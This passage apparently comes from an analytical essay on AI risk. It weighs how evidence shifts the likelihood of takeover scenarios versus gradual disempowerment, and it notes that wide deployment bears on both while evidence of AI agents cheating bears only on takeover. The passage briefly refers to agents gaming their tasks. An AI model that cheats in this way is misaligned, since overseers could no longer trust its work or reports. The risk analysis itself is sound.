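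The effect of evidence also depends on which premise it concerns. Both the takeover models and the gradual disempowerment model assume wide deployment, so a finding about deployment changes the probability of both. The evidence of agents cheating is relevant only to the takeover models. If developers found an easy way to train out such behaviour, the takeover models would become less probable, but the probability of gradual disempowerment would not change.
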